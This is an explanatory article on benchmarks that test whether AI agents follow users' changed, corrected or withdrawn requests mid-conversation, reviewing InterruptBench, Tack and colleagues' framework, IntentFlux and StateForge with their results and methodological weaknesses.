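An agent may fail after an interruption because it has lost track of the goal, or because it has the right goal but can't fix the state of the environment. InterruptBench's success rate doesn't separate these causes. In the failed map run, either could explain why the form contained the old origin.

Four versions of the same task would help to separate them:

| What the agent reads | Website reset to its starting state | Website as the earlier work left it |
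|---|---|---|
| The final request only | Basic ability to do the task | Recovery without a change of goal |
| The original request, then the change | Tracking without recovery | Tracking and recovery, as in InterruptBench |

If agents do well when given only the final request on a half-finished website but badly when given the changed conversation on a clean one, they have trouble tracking the goal. The opposite result would point to trouble with recovery. Testers would have to tell the agent about any reset, because otherwise the transcript would describe a filled-in form that is now empty.

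*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) uses a similar pairing. Each task runs once on a normal website and once with an added obstacle, such as a false "Saved" message, while the instruction, starting state and success criterion stay the same. The grader checks that the agent made every required change and that it changed nothing else. In the hotel example, the second check would catch an agent that booked the 19th but forgot to cancel the 12th.

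Recovery can be hard even when the user never changes the goal. In a task from *ClawForge* (2026), someone has already created a to-do item and a calendar event for a release. The agent must add a missing file and email a recap without creating the item or event again. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 90% of the time and Kimi-K2.5 only 17%. Models that didn't inspect the existing work tended to create duplicates.

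Another way to separate the two abilities is to grade what the agent reports and what it does independently. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) does this in its order-service tasks, where one model takes over a conversation that another began. It scores the new model once on whether it recognizes that an address update is complete and again on whether it avoids repeating the update. InterruptBench could do something similar by copying the map conversation just after the interruption and asking the agent in the copy where the trip starts. If the agent answers "Randyland" in the copy but leaves downtown Pittsburgh in the form during the original run, it has understood the change but failed to act on it.

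## Fixed benchmarks turned into conversations with changing goals

InterruptBench doesn't measure how much an interruption lowers performance, because its agents never get the complete request in one message. Tack and colleagues' framework, published in July 2026, adds that baseline by also giving agents the original task in one message. Like Zou and colleagues, they keep an existing benchmark task as the final goal, invent an earlier history for it and reuse the original grader. The method works for any task with a checkable answer. They used it on school mathematics, database queries, research questions and software repair, and added task switches, which InterruptBench doesn't have.

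### A goal as a function with arguments

The framework divides a goal into a function $f$ and a set of arguments $C = \{c_1, \ldots, c_N\}$. The function is what the user wants to find out or get done, and the arguments are the facts and conditions that narrow it down. "Function" does not mean a tool here. In a word problem, the function is the quantity to compute. In a database question, it is the shape of the result, such as a list or a count, and the arguments are the filters that select the rows to include.

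At turn $t$ the user has a function $f_t$ and arguments $C_t$, which together fix a correct answer $y_t$. The agent has heard only some of these arguments, $C_t^{\text{rev}}$. Three kinds of event can follow:

$$\text{Reveal:}\quad f_{t+1} = f_t, \quad C_{t+1} = C_t, \quad C_{t+1}^{\text{rev}} = C_t^{\text{rev}} \cup \{c\}$$

$$\text{Revision:}\quad f_{t+1} = f_t, \quad C_{t+1} = (C_t \setminus \{c'\}) \cup \{c\}$$

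$$\text{Switch:}\quad f_{t+1} \neq f_t, \quad C_{t+1}^{\text{rev}} = C_t^{\text{rev}} \cap C_{t+1}$$

In a reveal, the user mentions a detail $c$ that was part of the goal all along. Laban and colleagues use only reveals in their experiments. In a revision, the user replaces a detail $c'$ that the agent has already heard with $c$, and $c$ also replaces $c'$ in the revealed set. In a switch, the user moves to another function with its own arguments, and the details already revealed carry over if they still apply. No event withdraws a requirement without replacing it, so the framework doesn't test retractions.

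### Working backwards from the last turn

To build each conversation, GPT-5.1 first extracts the function $f^*$ and arguments $C^*$ from the original task. For database questions, both instead come directly from the reference query. The conversation must end with $f_T = f^*$ and $C_T^{\text{rev}} = C^*$.

GPT-5.1 then invents a false earlier value for each revision and an earlier task for each switch. For example, one research question asks for the name of an ancient village in a National Historic Landmark that dates back to A.D. 1350. GPT-5.1 proposed A.D. 1400 as a false date for the user to correct later. For the earlier task, it proposed asking how long the landmark's trail is.

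The false value has to differ from the true one by a simple swap. Tack and colleagues reject an edit that turns "48" into "48 of her closest friends", because a later message saying "48" does not retract the detail about friends, and an agent could reasonably keep it. The earlier task has to share a setting with the final one but ask for something else, and any facts that GPT-5.1 invents for the earlier task must not affect the final answer. GPT-5.1 checks this by solving the final task with and without those facts. It also checks that the extracted goal leads to the same answer as the original wording. GPT-5.1 is also one of the models under test, so this filtering may favor items that it handles consistently.

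A scheduler then puts the events in order. With $g$ switches, $p$ revisions and $T$ user turns, it needs

$$T \geq 1 + g + p$$

because the first turn sets up the first task and each switch or revision takes a turn of its own. The other $T - 1 - g - p$ turns only reveal details. The scheduler makes sure that the user gives a false value before correcting it, and that no detail turns up under a task it doesn't belong to. Finally, a program writes each event as a user message. The agent responds to every message, but the grader scores only the last response.

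### A bakery problem in five turns

In an invented word problem, a bakery baked 12 trays of 20 rolls and sold 150 rolls, and the task is to find how many were left. The answer is $12 \times 20 - 150 = 90$. To turn this into a conversation with one switch and one revision, we need an earlier task and a false value. The user could first ask how much the bakery would earn if it sold every roll at €0.50, and could initially think that a tray holds 16 rolls. In a five-turn conversation, this leaves two turns for reveals.

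| Turn | Event | Function | Arguments the agent has heard | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | possible earnings | 12 trays, €0.50 a roll | not yet fixed |
| 2 | reveal | possible earnings | 12 trays, €0.50 a roll, 16 rolls a tray | €96 |
| 3 | switch | rolls left over | 12 trays, 16 rolls a tray | not yet fixed |
| 4 | reveal | rolls left over | 12 trays, 16 rolls a tray, 150 sold | 42 |
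| 5 | revision | rolls left over | 12 trays, 20 rolls a tray, 150 sold | 90 |

In the last message, the user says only that a tray holds 20 rolls. To answer, the agent has to remember the question from turn 3, the number of trays from turn 1 and the number sold from turn 4, and ignore the price.

The wrong answers in this example show where the agent failed. An agent that says 42 has used the old number of rolls per tray. One that says €120 has taken in the correction but gone back to the old question, and one that says €96 has missed both changes. The grader gives all three a zero, as it does an agent that understood everything but subtracted incorrectly. For this reason, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) object in *When Users Change Their Minds*, which introduces IntentFlux, that the framework measures whether an agent ends up following the changed task but can't separate failures due to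 outdated requirements from other errors in long conversations.

### Scores with six changes

The main experiment covers nine models, among them GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and the open models Kimi K2.6 and Mistral Large 3. Each conversation has seven turns, with two reveals, two revisions and two switches after the opening request. The tasks come from four benchmarks:

- GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems (200 items)
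- BIRD-SQL, in which the model writes a database query to answer a question (100 items)
- BrowseComp+, in which it searches a collection of documents for an answer that meets several conditions (100 items)
- SWE-bench Verified, in which it fixes real bugs in Python projects (50 items)

The samples are small because a seven-turn conversation can require seven agent runs in a row, each with a longer history than the last.

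Scores fell substantially across model families. On GSM8K, GPT-5.5 dropped from 99.0% when each problem came in a single message to 80.5% when goals changed. On SWE-bench Verified, which is much harder, it fell only from 86% to 80%. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of tasks solved by GPT-5.1, then by GPT-5.5. The last row gives the six-change condition, and the rows above it give simpler conversations.

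| Conversation | GSM8K | BIRD-SQL | BrowseComp+ | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 98.0 / 99.0 | 72 / 80 | 49 / 65 | 72 / 86 |
| Two reveals | 97.0 / 96.0 | 72 / 76 | 45 / 46 | 50 / 80 |
| Two revisions | 96.5 / 97.0 | 72 / 77 | 47 / 61 | 62 / 90 |
| Two switches | 87.0 / 87.5 | 59 / 65 | 45 / 62 | 0 / 82 |
| Two revisions, two switches | 82.0 / 84.5 | 65 / 68 | 33 / 54 | 0 / 80 |
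| Two of each | 82.0 / 80.5 | 66 / 71 | 34 / 57 | 0 / 80 |

Several of the zero scores on SWE-bench Verified involve agents that exhausted their budget of tool calls. Such an agent fails whether or not it knows what the user wants, so GPT-5.1's zeros on this benchmark don't show that it is completely unable to follow a changed request. Nor are these scores evidence about stale arguments. They do suggest that a user who moves from one coding task to another can use up an agent's resources, which is a separate practical problem.

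Conversation length alone doesn't seem to explain the loss on GSM8K. When Tack and colleagues stretched a four-turn conversation to seven turns by repeating messages, GPT-5.1's score stayed about the same (87.0% and 87.5%). With six changes over seven turns, it fell to 82.0%.

More thinking before each reply made little difference either. With six changes, GPT-5.1 scored 83.0% on GSM8K without its reasoning mode and 82.0% with it. On BIRD-SQL, it scored 64% without and 66% with. Model size mattered more. GPT-5.4 and its two smaller versions, mini and nano, scored nearly the same on GSM8K when the task came in a single message, but nano's score fell much further when the goal changed during the conversation. Changing goals also lowered scores more on harder questions. Removing BIRD-SQL's optional hints about the subject matter lowered GPT-5.5's score, relative to its score with hints, by 3.6%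 in a single message and by 9.0% in a conversation with changes.

### Why a new task costs more than a new value

Conversations with two revisions and conversations with two switches both have three turns, so the table compares them at equal length. On GSM8K, GPT-5.5's score fell by two points with two revisions and by 11.5 with two switches, while GPT-5.1's fell by 1.5 and 11 points. On BIRD-SQL, GPT-5.5 lost three points with two revisions and 15 with two switches.

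Revisions are the most direct test for stale arguments. GPT-5.5 handled them well on all four benchmarks and gained four points on SWE-bench Verified, or two more bugs fixed. GPT-5.1 lost ten points on SWE-bench Verified but no more than two on any other benchmark.

Tack and colleagues attribute the lower scores after switches to the fact that most of what the agent has been working on no longer matters, whereas a revision makes only one value out of date. They call the switch consistently the most challenging kind of change, but their results don't fully support this. On BrowseComp+, GPT-5.5's score fell three points with two switches and 19 with two reveals. On SWE-bench Verified, its lowest score among the three simple conversations also came with reveals, though only by one bug.

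How GPT-5.1 writes the earlier research questions may explain the exception. Its instructions for BrowseComp+ require each earlier answer to lead naturally to the next question. In the village example, one earlier question is which landmark near Santa Fe contains both an old village and a walking trail. An agent that answers this has done a good part of the final search before the user asks for it. But in a conversation with reveals, the agent may start searching with a single clue that fits hundreds of places. So the earlier question in a BrowseComp+ "switch" is partly a helpful first step, and it would be surprising if such a switch hurt performance as much as one on GSM8K.

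The claim that performance generally degrades as more kinds of change are added also has an exception. On BIRD-SQL, GPT-5.5 scored 65% with two switches, 68% with revisions added and 71% with reveals added as well, and GPT-5.1's score rose in the same way. On GSM8K, the losses do add up. The three simple conversations lowered GPT-5.5's score by a total of 16.5 points, and the combined one lowered it by 18.5.

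What happens after a switch may be part of the reason. In the GSM8K conversations with six changes, Tack and colleagues found that models did substantially worse when a reveal or revision followed the switch than when the switch came last, although the underlying problems were about equally easy. It seems that models can often pick up a new question when it is the latest thing the user said, but have trouble combining it with facts from before the switch and updates from after it. The bakery conversation also continues after the switch. Its last message is about trays, and an agent that used only that message could not tell what to calculate.

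Thakur, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SteerSearch*, observed a related error in more detail. They interrupted small search models with a new question while the models were still working on an earlier one. In one case, a model has identified the Harlem Globetrotters as the team Louis Dunbar played for when the user asks how many countries the team has played in. Models trained only on fixed questions may look up the right evidence for the new question and still answer the old one, an error that Thakur and colleagues call answer-target anchoring. One such model, with three billion parameters, averaged 33.9% on four sets of multi-step questions when it received each question whole, and 11.1% when it received the question as a series of interruptions. In these cases the agent's tool calls would look correct and only the final answer would be wrong, so a test that checked only the arguments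 would miss the error.

Training on changing goals recovers part of the loss. Thakur and colleagues raised their model's score from 11.1% to 31.3% by interrupting it during training. Tack and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on GSM8K conversations for fewer than 50 steps. Its score with changing goals rose from 64% to 76%, while its single-message score barely changed (94% to 95%). They suspect that models normally learn to use whatever is in the context and get little practice discarding it.

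Revisions lower performance more on some tasks than on others. *TRIAD* (2026), a test of search over images and text, compares requests made in one message with the same requests spread over a conversation. Spreading them out lowered the quality of the ranked results in 39 of 40 comparisons, mostly in conversations where the user revised a condition. The overall effect was smaller in conversations without revisions. The reason may be that solving a word problem again from the corrected number replaces the old result, whereas an old condition can still partly affect the ranking in a search. This explanation is a guess, but it is a reason not to assume that the two-point drop on GSM8K applies to other kinds of task.

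### Asking the model what the user wants

At the end of every turn on GSM8K, Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to state what the user currently wanted, and a second model compared each statement with the true goal. They did this to distinguish losing track of the goal from failing to act on it.

| Kind of change | One change | Two changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal | 99% | 98% |
| Revision | 98% | 96% |
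| Switch | 89% | 82% |

GPT-5.1 almost always identified the goal correctly after a revision, but got it wrong in roughly one in five cases after two switches. Its final answers showed a similar pattern, with 96.5% correct after two revisions and 87.0% after two switches. On this benchmark, losing track of the question could explain the entire drop in accuracy after a switch.

The two sets of figures don't match exactly, however. After two switches, GPT-5.1 solved more problems than it described correctly. One reason may be that the probe covers every turn, while the grader covers only the last. The judge may also have rejected descriptions that were good enough to solve the problem. And asking a model to state the goal can change its behavior, because it makes the model review the conversation when it otherwise might not.

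### Two kinds of reminder

The recap experiments take the opposite approach to the same question, using GPT-5.5 on BIRD-SQL. In the first, which Tack and colleagues call prompt recap, every message after the opening one instructs the model to list all applicable conditions before answering. The model still has to work out the current goal itself.

In the second, the oracle recap, the message contains the correct list of conditions. Suppose the user asked for a list of certain bank customers and now wants the count instead. The recap restates the new question and adds that the customers should be female, born before 1950 and from the district of Sokolov. If the user had first said 1960 and then corrected it to 1950, the recap would give only 1950. The simulator has access to the true goal at each turn, so it can write the conditions without error.

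Both reminders helped. In conversations with switches, the oracle recap raised GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 75%. But no kind of conversation reached the single-message score of 80%, even with the full goal restated at every turn. Taken at face value, ten of the 15 points lost to switches came from losing track of the goal, and the other five from failing to act on a goal stated in the latest message. A better record of what the user wants would therefore not be enough for this kind of agent.

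The remaining five points are only five questions out of 100, so their exact number means little, although the shortfall appears in every condition. Part of the gap may also come from the recap's wording rather than the conversation, if the original question was easier to understand. A program writes the recap from the parts of the reference query, and the results can be clumsy. The Sokolov question, for example, becomes "Among the account opened, how many customers are there?" Giving the model only the recap text, in a new conversation, would show which is responsible. The score would be 80% if the conversation history caused the gap and 75% if the wording did.

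Other experiments suggest that the conversation history could be to blame. For conversations that models consistently failed, *TurnFlow* (2026) collects all the user's facts and constraints into one fresh prompt, which makes a substantial proportion of the failures solvable. This is close to the missing control, whereas a recap inside the conversation leaves the earlier turns in place, including the model's own queries with the old filters. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that deleting a model's past replies, much as Li and colleagues did, partly restored scores on GSM8K problems that the user revealed piece by piece. It also reports that those replies had often distracted or confused the models. Neither experiment changed the user's goal, so outdated replies could do more harm in conversations where it does change, like those on BIRD-SQL.

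Zhang and colleagues found a similar shortfall with IntentFlux when they supplied the true final goal alongside the old dialogue. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that open models could answer with an old value while a simple classifier could still read the current one from their internal activations. The oracle recap results suggest that GPT-5.5 likewise has the information but doesn't use it.

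The probe and the recaps cover different models and tasks, so they can't be combined into one explanation of why scores drop. On GSM8K, GPT-5.1 usually identified the new question, but it misidentified it often enough to account for its lower scores after switches. On BIRD-SQL, GPT-5.5 had some trouble even when it didn't need to identify anything.

### Users who announce every change

On most of the benchmarks, a program writes the user's messages by joining a stock opening to the exact text of the new detail. A revision might begin with "Wait, I need to correct that" and a reveal with "One more thing". The openings differ by type of event, so the model can identify the type of change from the first few words. For BrowseComp+, a language model rewrites the messages in a more casual style, and an automatic check makes sure that names, numbers and other key details survive. The printed sample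 rewrite begins by asking the agent to ignore the last bit, which signals the change almost as clearly.

All the changes are therefore explicit, and the revisions are about as easy as they can be. Each revision changes a single value, and the swap rule leaves little room for that change to affect other values, as happened with the check-out date in the hotel example. Revisions lower performance only slightly, which is good evidence that strong models can follow a correction when the user labels it as one and spells it out, but weak evidence about how they handle an implied change, such as when a user mentions in passing that her sister is coming.

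Tack and colleagues also assume one change per turn and name this as a limitation, since real users may correct a detail and switch tasks in the same message. Their own sample contains a small exception, a turn that corrects two numbers. Two changes in one message could be harder to handle than two separate changes, because the agent might act on one and overlook the other, or easier, because the final request would be spread over fewer turns.

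### One grade at the end

The method takes little work because it scores only the last turn. The benchmark already has a reference answer for the original task, whereas each invented earlier task would need a new answer and a way to check it. Tack and colleagues openly accept this trade-off, but last-turn scoring misses a lot when agents act on the world. An agent could email the wrong person at turn 3 and still get full marks at turn 7. An agent that missed a switch at turn 3 but caught up when the user added a detail at turn 4 would also get the same score as one that followed every step.

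When the original task comes at the end, the final, true value is always the one in the public benchmark. A model that remembers the problem from its training data could therefore answer correctly while paying little attention to the correction, and the test would count this as successful tracking. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original bug fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Such recall may partly explain GPT-5.5's small losses on SWE-bench Verified. Revising from the public value to a new one would remove this advantage. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this and works out a new reference answer for each revised task.

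The framework also inherits the original graders' errors. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, including tests that reject working fixes. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports annotation errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD's Mini-Dev set, such as a reference query that counts kindergarten pupils when the question asks about grades 1 to 12.

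The comparison is between the same task given in one message and in a conversation, so errors of this sort would cancel out if they lowered both scores equally. On BIRD-SQL they may not, because the conversation takes its function and filters from the reference query. A user in the conversation could therefore ask to include kindergarten when the original question leaves it out. If the baseline uses the original wording, a faulty reference query would lower the model's score on the single message but not in the conversation, making the loss from changing goals look smaller than it is.

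## Replaced and withdrawn requirements: IntentFlux

Tack and colleagues' framework has no event for dropping a requirement without replacing it. IntentFlux, which Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026, includes such events, but only when dropping the requirement would change the answer. The method is otherwise much the same.

### A goal as a set of requirements

Zhang and colleagues represent a goal as a finite set of short requirements, $G = \{g_1, \ldots, g_n\}$. The user starts with a set $G_0$ and edits it in three ways:

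$$\text{Add}(g):\quad G_{t+1} = G_t \cup \{g\}$$

$$\text{Delete}(g):\quad G_{t+1} = G_t \setminus \{g\}$$

$$\text{Replace}(g, g'):\quad G_{t+1} = (G_t \setminus \{g\}) \cup \{g'\}$$

After the last edit, the requirements match those of the original task, $G^*$. Replacements are revisions and deletions are retractions, but an addition often just supplies a detail that the user hadn't mentioned yet. There are no task switches.

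Outdated information comes in two forms. A variant is a false value that the user later replaces with the true one, and a decoy is an extra requirement that the user later withdraws. Suppose the original task is to find the cheapest hotel in Lisbon for 19 to 21 June. A conversation could then make these edits:

| Step | Edit | Requirements afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | cheapest hotel, Lisbon, 12 to 14 June |
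| 2 | add the decoy | cheapest hotel, Lisbon, 12 to 14 June, pool |
| 3 | replace the variant | cheapest hotel, Lisbon, 19 to 21 June, pool |
| 4 | delete the decoy | cheapest hotel, Lisbon, 19 to 21 June |

The simulated user, played by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then asks for the final answer without repeating the requirements. It works through a separate queue of edits for each requirement, so the true dates always come after the false ones, though edits to other requirements can come between them. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of its messages and found that 96% expressed the scheduled edit faithfully. Most of the exceptions were needless repetitions.

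The tasks cover programming, school mathematics, database queries, table captions, summaries and BFCL function calls. The full pool has 627 tasks, with the same number of each kind as Laban and colleagues prepared for their experiments on splitting up requests, so the two sets almost certainly share their source tasks.

### Why a decoy has to change the answer

A retraction tests very little if the answer is the same either way. Suppose hotel A costs €110 and has no pool, while hotel B costs €140 and has one. An agent that still insists on a pool will pick B, which is wrong, so the pool works as a decoy. A withdrawn price limit of €150 wouldn't work, because A is the cheapest hotel with or without it. If $y(G)$ is a correct answer to the goal $G$ and $s$ is the grader's score, a decoy $d$ has to satisfy

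$$s\big(y(G^* \cup \{d\})\big) \neq s\big(y(G^*)\big)$$

Some of the withdrawn constraints in InterruptBench were probably like the price limit, which would help explain why agents often succeeded there without being told of the retraction. For IntentFlux, human annotators inspected every variant and decoy. Zhang and colleagues don't report the direct check of leaving out the message that withdraws the decoy and measuring how often agents still succeed.

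Tests that score each requirement separately face a related difficulty, because a reply can meet an old requirement by coincidence. Yang (2026), in *When Instructions Change*, gives the example of a 500-word limit that the user raises to 800. A 400-word reply satisfies both limits, so it is no evidence that the model is still following the old one. If the user lifts a ban on the first person and the reply contains no "I", the model may have had no reason to use it. Pure bans of this kind made up 37.8% of the lapsed requirements in Yang's data, and Yang leaves them out when counting violations. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026), which tracks requirements in conversations about code, counts a relapse only if the output follows a withdrawn requirement and no current requirement calls for the same behavior.

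Tests of this kind can identify which old requirement a model obeyed, but IntentFlux's scores can't, because they depend only on whether the final result is right. Because of IntentFlux's filter, an agent that obeys a decoy should fail, but agents can also fail for other reasons.

### Full credit with and without changes

Most of the tasks are simply right or wrong, but captions and summaries receive a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues' main measure, the current-ground-truth-intent alignment rate (CAR), is the share of all $N$ tasks that earn full credit. The intent-drift gap (IDG) is the difference between this rate on the single-message baseline, which they call "clean", and in a conversation with changes:

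$$\text{CAR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_i = 1], \qquad \text{IDG} = \text{CAR}_{\text{clean}} - \text{CAR}_{\text{drift}}$$

Claude Opus 4.7, for example, earned full credit on 74 of the 125 test tasks when each came in a single message, and on 23 in the hardest conversations. Its CAR fell from 0.592 to 0.184, so its IDG is 0.408.

| Model | Single message | Easy | Medium | Hard | IDG (hard) |
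|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.184 | 0.408 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.200 | 0.384 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.264 | 0.368 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.304 | 0.232 | 0.344 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.264 | 0.224 | 0.384 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.304 | 0.200 | 0.392 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.312 | 0.192 | 0.448 |
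| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.232 | 0.360 |

The difficulty levels allow up to one, three or five variants per requirement, and the same number of decoys. The actual numbers are lower because not every candidate fits into a conversation. On the full pool, the average number of variants rose from 0.95 at the easy level to 2.24 at the hard level, and the average number of decoys rose from 0.61 to 2.50. The conversations also grew from about 13 turns to 37.

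Every model's performance dropped a lot, and the 95% confidence intervals for the hard gap are all well above zero. The intervals overlap heavily, so the table can't be used to rank the models by how well they cope with changes.

The drop is steeper than it looks because 42 of the 125 tasks are captions or summaries, where full credit is practically out of reach. Gemini 3.5 Flash never earned full credit on these, with or without changes. If Opus didn't either, it solved 89% of the other 83 tasks when each was given in a single message and 28% in the hard conversations. However, an audit could recover the intended final goal from only 95% of the test cases, so the agent may have had no fair chance on about six tasks. This could account for up to 0.05 of each gap.

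### What the longer conversation explains

Zhang and colleagues built a turn-matched control to test whether length alone causes the loss. In this control, the user gives all the final requirements in the first message and then confirms on each later turn that nothing has changed. Qwen3.5-122B's mean score, which includes partial credit, was 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in the control, and 0.469 in conversations with the same number of turns in which the requirements changed. The number of turns alone therefore does not explain the loss.

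In the repair experiments described below, the same model has a mean score of 0.367 on the same tasks. That score comes from medium-difficulty conversations, but Zhang and colleagues don't state the difficulty of those used for the 0.469 score. The breakdown by task type implies 50 fully correct answers in the 0.469 run, a CAR of 0.400. In the main results, the same model reached only 0.288 even at the easy level. Another table gives its mean score at medium difficulty as 0.240, the same as its CAR, which would mean that it earned no partial credit on any caption or summary. These figures clearly come from different runs, so it is safest to compare 0.469 only with its own control.

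The small loss in the control comes entirely from the mathematics problems. On the other task types, control scores were about as high as those for a single message. Qwen3.5-122B solved 20 of the 21 mathematics problems in a single message, 14 in the control and 14 in the conversations with changes, so the changes did not lower the score beyond the effect of the extra turns. Zhang and colleagues attribute the control result to the model committing to an answer too early.

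A more serious limitation is that the control puts the whole request into one message, while the conversations with changes spread it over many. The drop from 0.778 to 0.469 is 40%, not much more than the 33% to 39% that Laban and colleagues measured from spreading out a request without changing it. The models and conversations differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but spreading out the request could plausibly account for most of the drop.

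The trend across difficulty levels is better evidence that the changes themselves lower scores, since the final requirements stay the same while the number of outdated ones increases. On all 627 tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash's mean score fell from 0.476 at the easy level to 0.419 and then to 0.384 at the hard level. The conversations also get longer, but the control suggests that length matters little outside mathematics. This points to an effect of roughly 0.09 between the easy and hard levels, much smaller than the gaps in the main table. That estimate leaves out the effect of the few changes in the easy conversations.

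### Function calls

Even this trend does not appear in tool use. On the 105 BFCL tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash's score rose from 0.657 at the easy level to 0.667 and then 0.705 at the harder levels, while its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, fell from 0.582 to 0.273. The rise amounts to five tasks and could easily be chance, but there is no sign that more outdated information made the tool calls worse.

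The conversation as a whole did hurt performance on function calls. On the 21 BFCL tasks in the test set, Gemini solved six, nine and seven fewer at the three levels than in a single message. Qwen3.5-122B solved 20 in a single message, 20 in the control and 14 in the conversations with changes. But function calls were also among the tasks where performance fell most when Laban and colleagues only split up the request. Because there is no downward trend across levels, IntentFlux offers little evidence that replaced values in particular caused the drop.

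The wrong calls that Zhang and colleagues inspected support this doubt. A common error after a replacement was to put the new value in the wrong argument. This error is easy to make in these tasks because Laban and colleagues chose BFCL items that require several calls in one answer. If the user wants forecasts for Lisbon and Porto and then changes the date for Lisbon, an agent may change the date for Porto instead. The agent has noticed the revision and has the right new date, but both calls are now wrong. After deletions, agents often left the withdrawn requirement out of their answers but still failed.

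BFCL's grader doesn't run these calls, so the agent also never sees their results. A wrong date counts as an error here even when, in practice, the call would have returned an empty list and prompted the agent to recheck the date.

### A restatement that hid the gap

Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-122B in a live environment. *VitaBench* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) simulates food delivery, in-store services and travel bookings, with 66 tools. Each task has a checklist of criteria, such as a restaurant within 500 meters, and the agent succeeds only if it meets every one. The table gives the average checklist score and the full-credit rate for 100 tasks.

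| Condition | Checklist score | Full-credit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Final goal given directly | 0.697 | 0.190 |
| Changes, no restatement | 0.594 | 0.190 |
| Changes, final goal restated at the end | 0.720 | 0.190 |
| True final goal supplied to the agent | 0.764 | 0.310 |

With changes, the checklist score fell by 0.103 (95% confidence interval 0.026 to 0.180), but the share of tasks that earned full credit didn't change. Most tasks already failed without changes, so their scores could fall without affecting that share. For example, an agent that meets eight of ten criteria without changes and seven with them doesn't get full credit either time. It's also possible that some tasks newly failed and an equal number newly succeeded.

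The third row comes from the original version of the experiment, in which the simulated user restated the complete final goal in the closing turns. The agent scored slightly better in this version than it did without any changes, so the changes would have looked harmless. But the agent did not have to work out the current goal from the conversation, because the user had just stated it. Zhang and colleagues noticed this and made the version without a restatement their main condition.

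Other tests could easily have the same flaw. A simulated user usually has the final goal in its instructions, so when an agent asks "Shall I go ahead?", the user may reply with a full summary of that goal. Real users sometimes do this too, but a good score then shows only that the agent can follow a request the user has just repeated.

The last row is also odd because the agent did better with the true goal supplied than when the user gave the goal directly. A clear list of requirements seems to help with the task itself, even when the agent hasn't lost track of the goal. So when such a list raises scores after a change, some of the improvement may be unrelated to the change.

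### Summarizing the history

Long-running agents often shorten their history, and a summary might be expected to remove old requirements. Zhang and colleagues tested this with two existing systems: Deep Agents, which keeps a rolling summary, and OpenHarness, which compacts the history in two phases. They again used Qwen3.5-122B and the medium-difficulty conversations.

| What the agent receives | Mean score | CAR |
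|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 0.367 | 0.264 |
| A rolling summary (Deep Agents) | 0.354 | 0.256 |
| A compacted history (OpenHarness) | 0.392 | 0.296 |
| The conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 | 0.368 |
| The conversation and the true list | 0.549 | – |
| The final request in a single message | 0.778 | – |

Neither system made much difference. According to Zhang and colleagues, this is because a shorter history can still contain both the old value and the new one, which leaves the model to decide which is current. For example, the summary "The user asked for 12 June and later mentioned the 19th" is accurate but hardly more useful than the original messages.

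It is less clear how much summarizing took place. Curme and Daugherty write in *Context Management for Deep Agents* that Deep Agents by default compresses a conversation only when it fills 85% of the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The user messages in an IntentFlux conversation average around 14,000 characters, a small fraction of the window in current models. Zhang and colleagues presumably lowered the threshold. If they didn't, the score of 0.354 reflects little more than the ordinary, uncompressed history.

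Curme and Daugherty themselves warn that an agent may lose track of what the user wants after a summary. They found that performance improved when the summary prompt had separate fields for the user's intent and the next steps. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a case study of coding agents, adds that a summary is a new text whose wording can change what seems settled. For example, a tentative "maybe with a pool" could become "the user requires a pool".

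Summaries can also weaken the influence of the latest interactions. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an agent's choice of next action departed from its choices with the full history, in a set of simulated everyday apps. The difference was 0.149 when the latest interactions were kept word for word after the previous summary, 0.233 when a new summary had absorbed them, and 0.289 when they were missing altogether. By this measure, the new summary kept only about 40% of their influence. Min and colleagues didn't study changed goals, but a user's correction is also a recent interaction, and it matters only if it changes what the agent does next.

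### Keeping a list of current requirements

In StateForge, Zhang and colleagues' own system, a model called the tracker updates a list of current requirements after every user message, removing any that the user has replaced or withdrawn. The system inserts this list between the old conversation and the newest message, so the agent reads it just before answering. A second tracker records the required output format, and a final check can send back an answer that violates that format.

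This raised the mean score from 0.367 to 0.467, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain from 0.030 to 0.171. The same model scored almost the same, 0.469, without help in the turn-matched comparison. If that run was also at medium difficulty, it would be hard to say that StateForge had improved anything, which is another reason to treat the two sets of figures separately.

The tracker also looks for conclusions that rest on an old requirement. *TurnFlow* includes a task about an anniversary dinner in which two of the guests' restrictions later no longer apply. Suppose one guest was avoiding meat, so the agent left a steakhouse off its shortlist. If she changes her mind, deleting "no meat" is not enough, because the shortlist still leaves out the steakhouse. The shortlist doesn't mention meat, so a summary would probably keep it as a useful result. The agent could then recommend the second-best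 restaurant even though its record of what the guests want is accurate.

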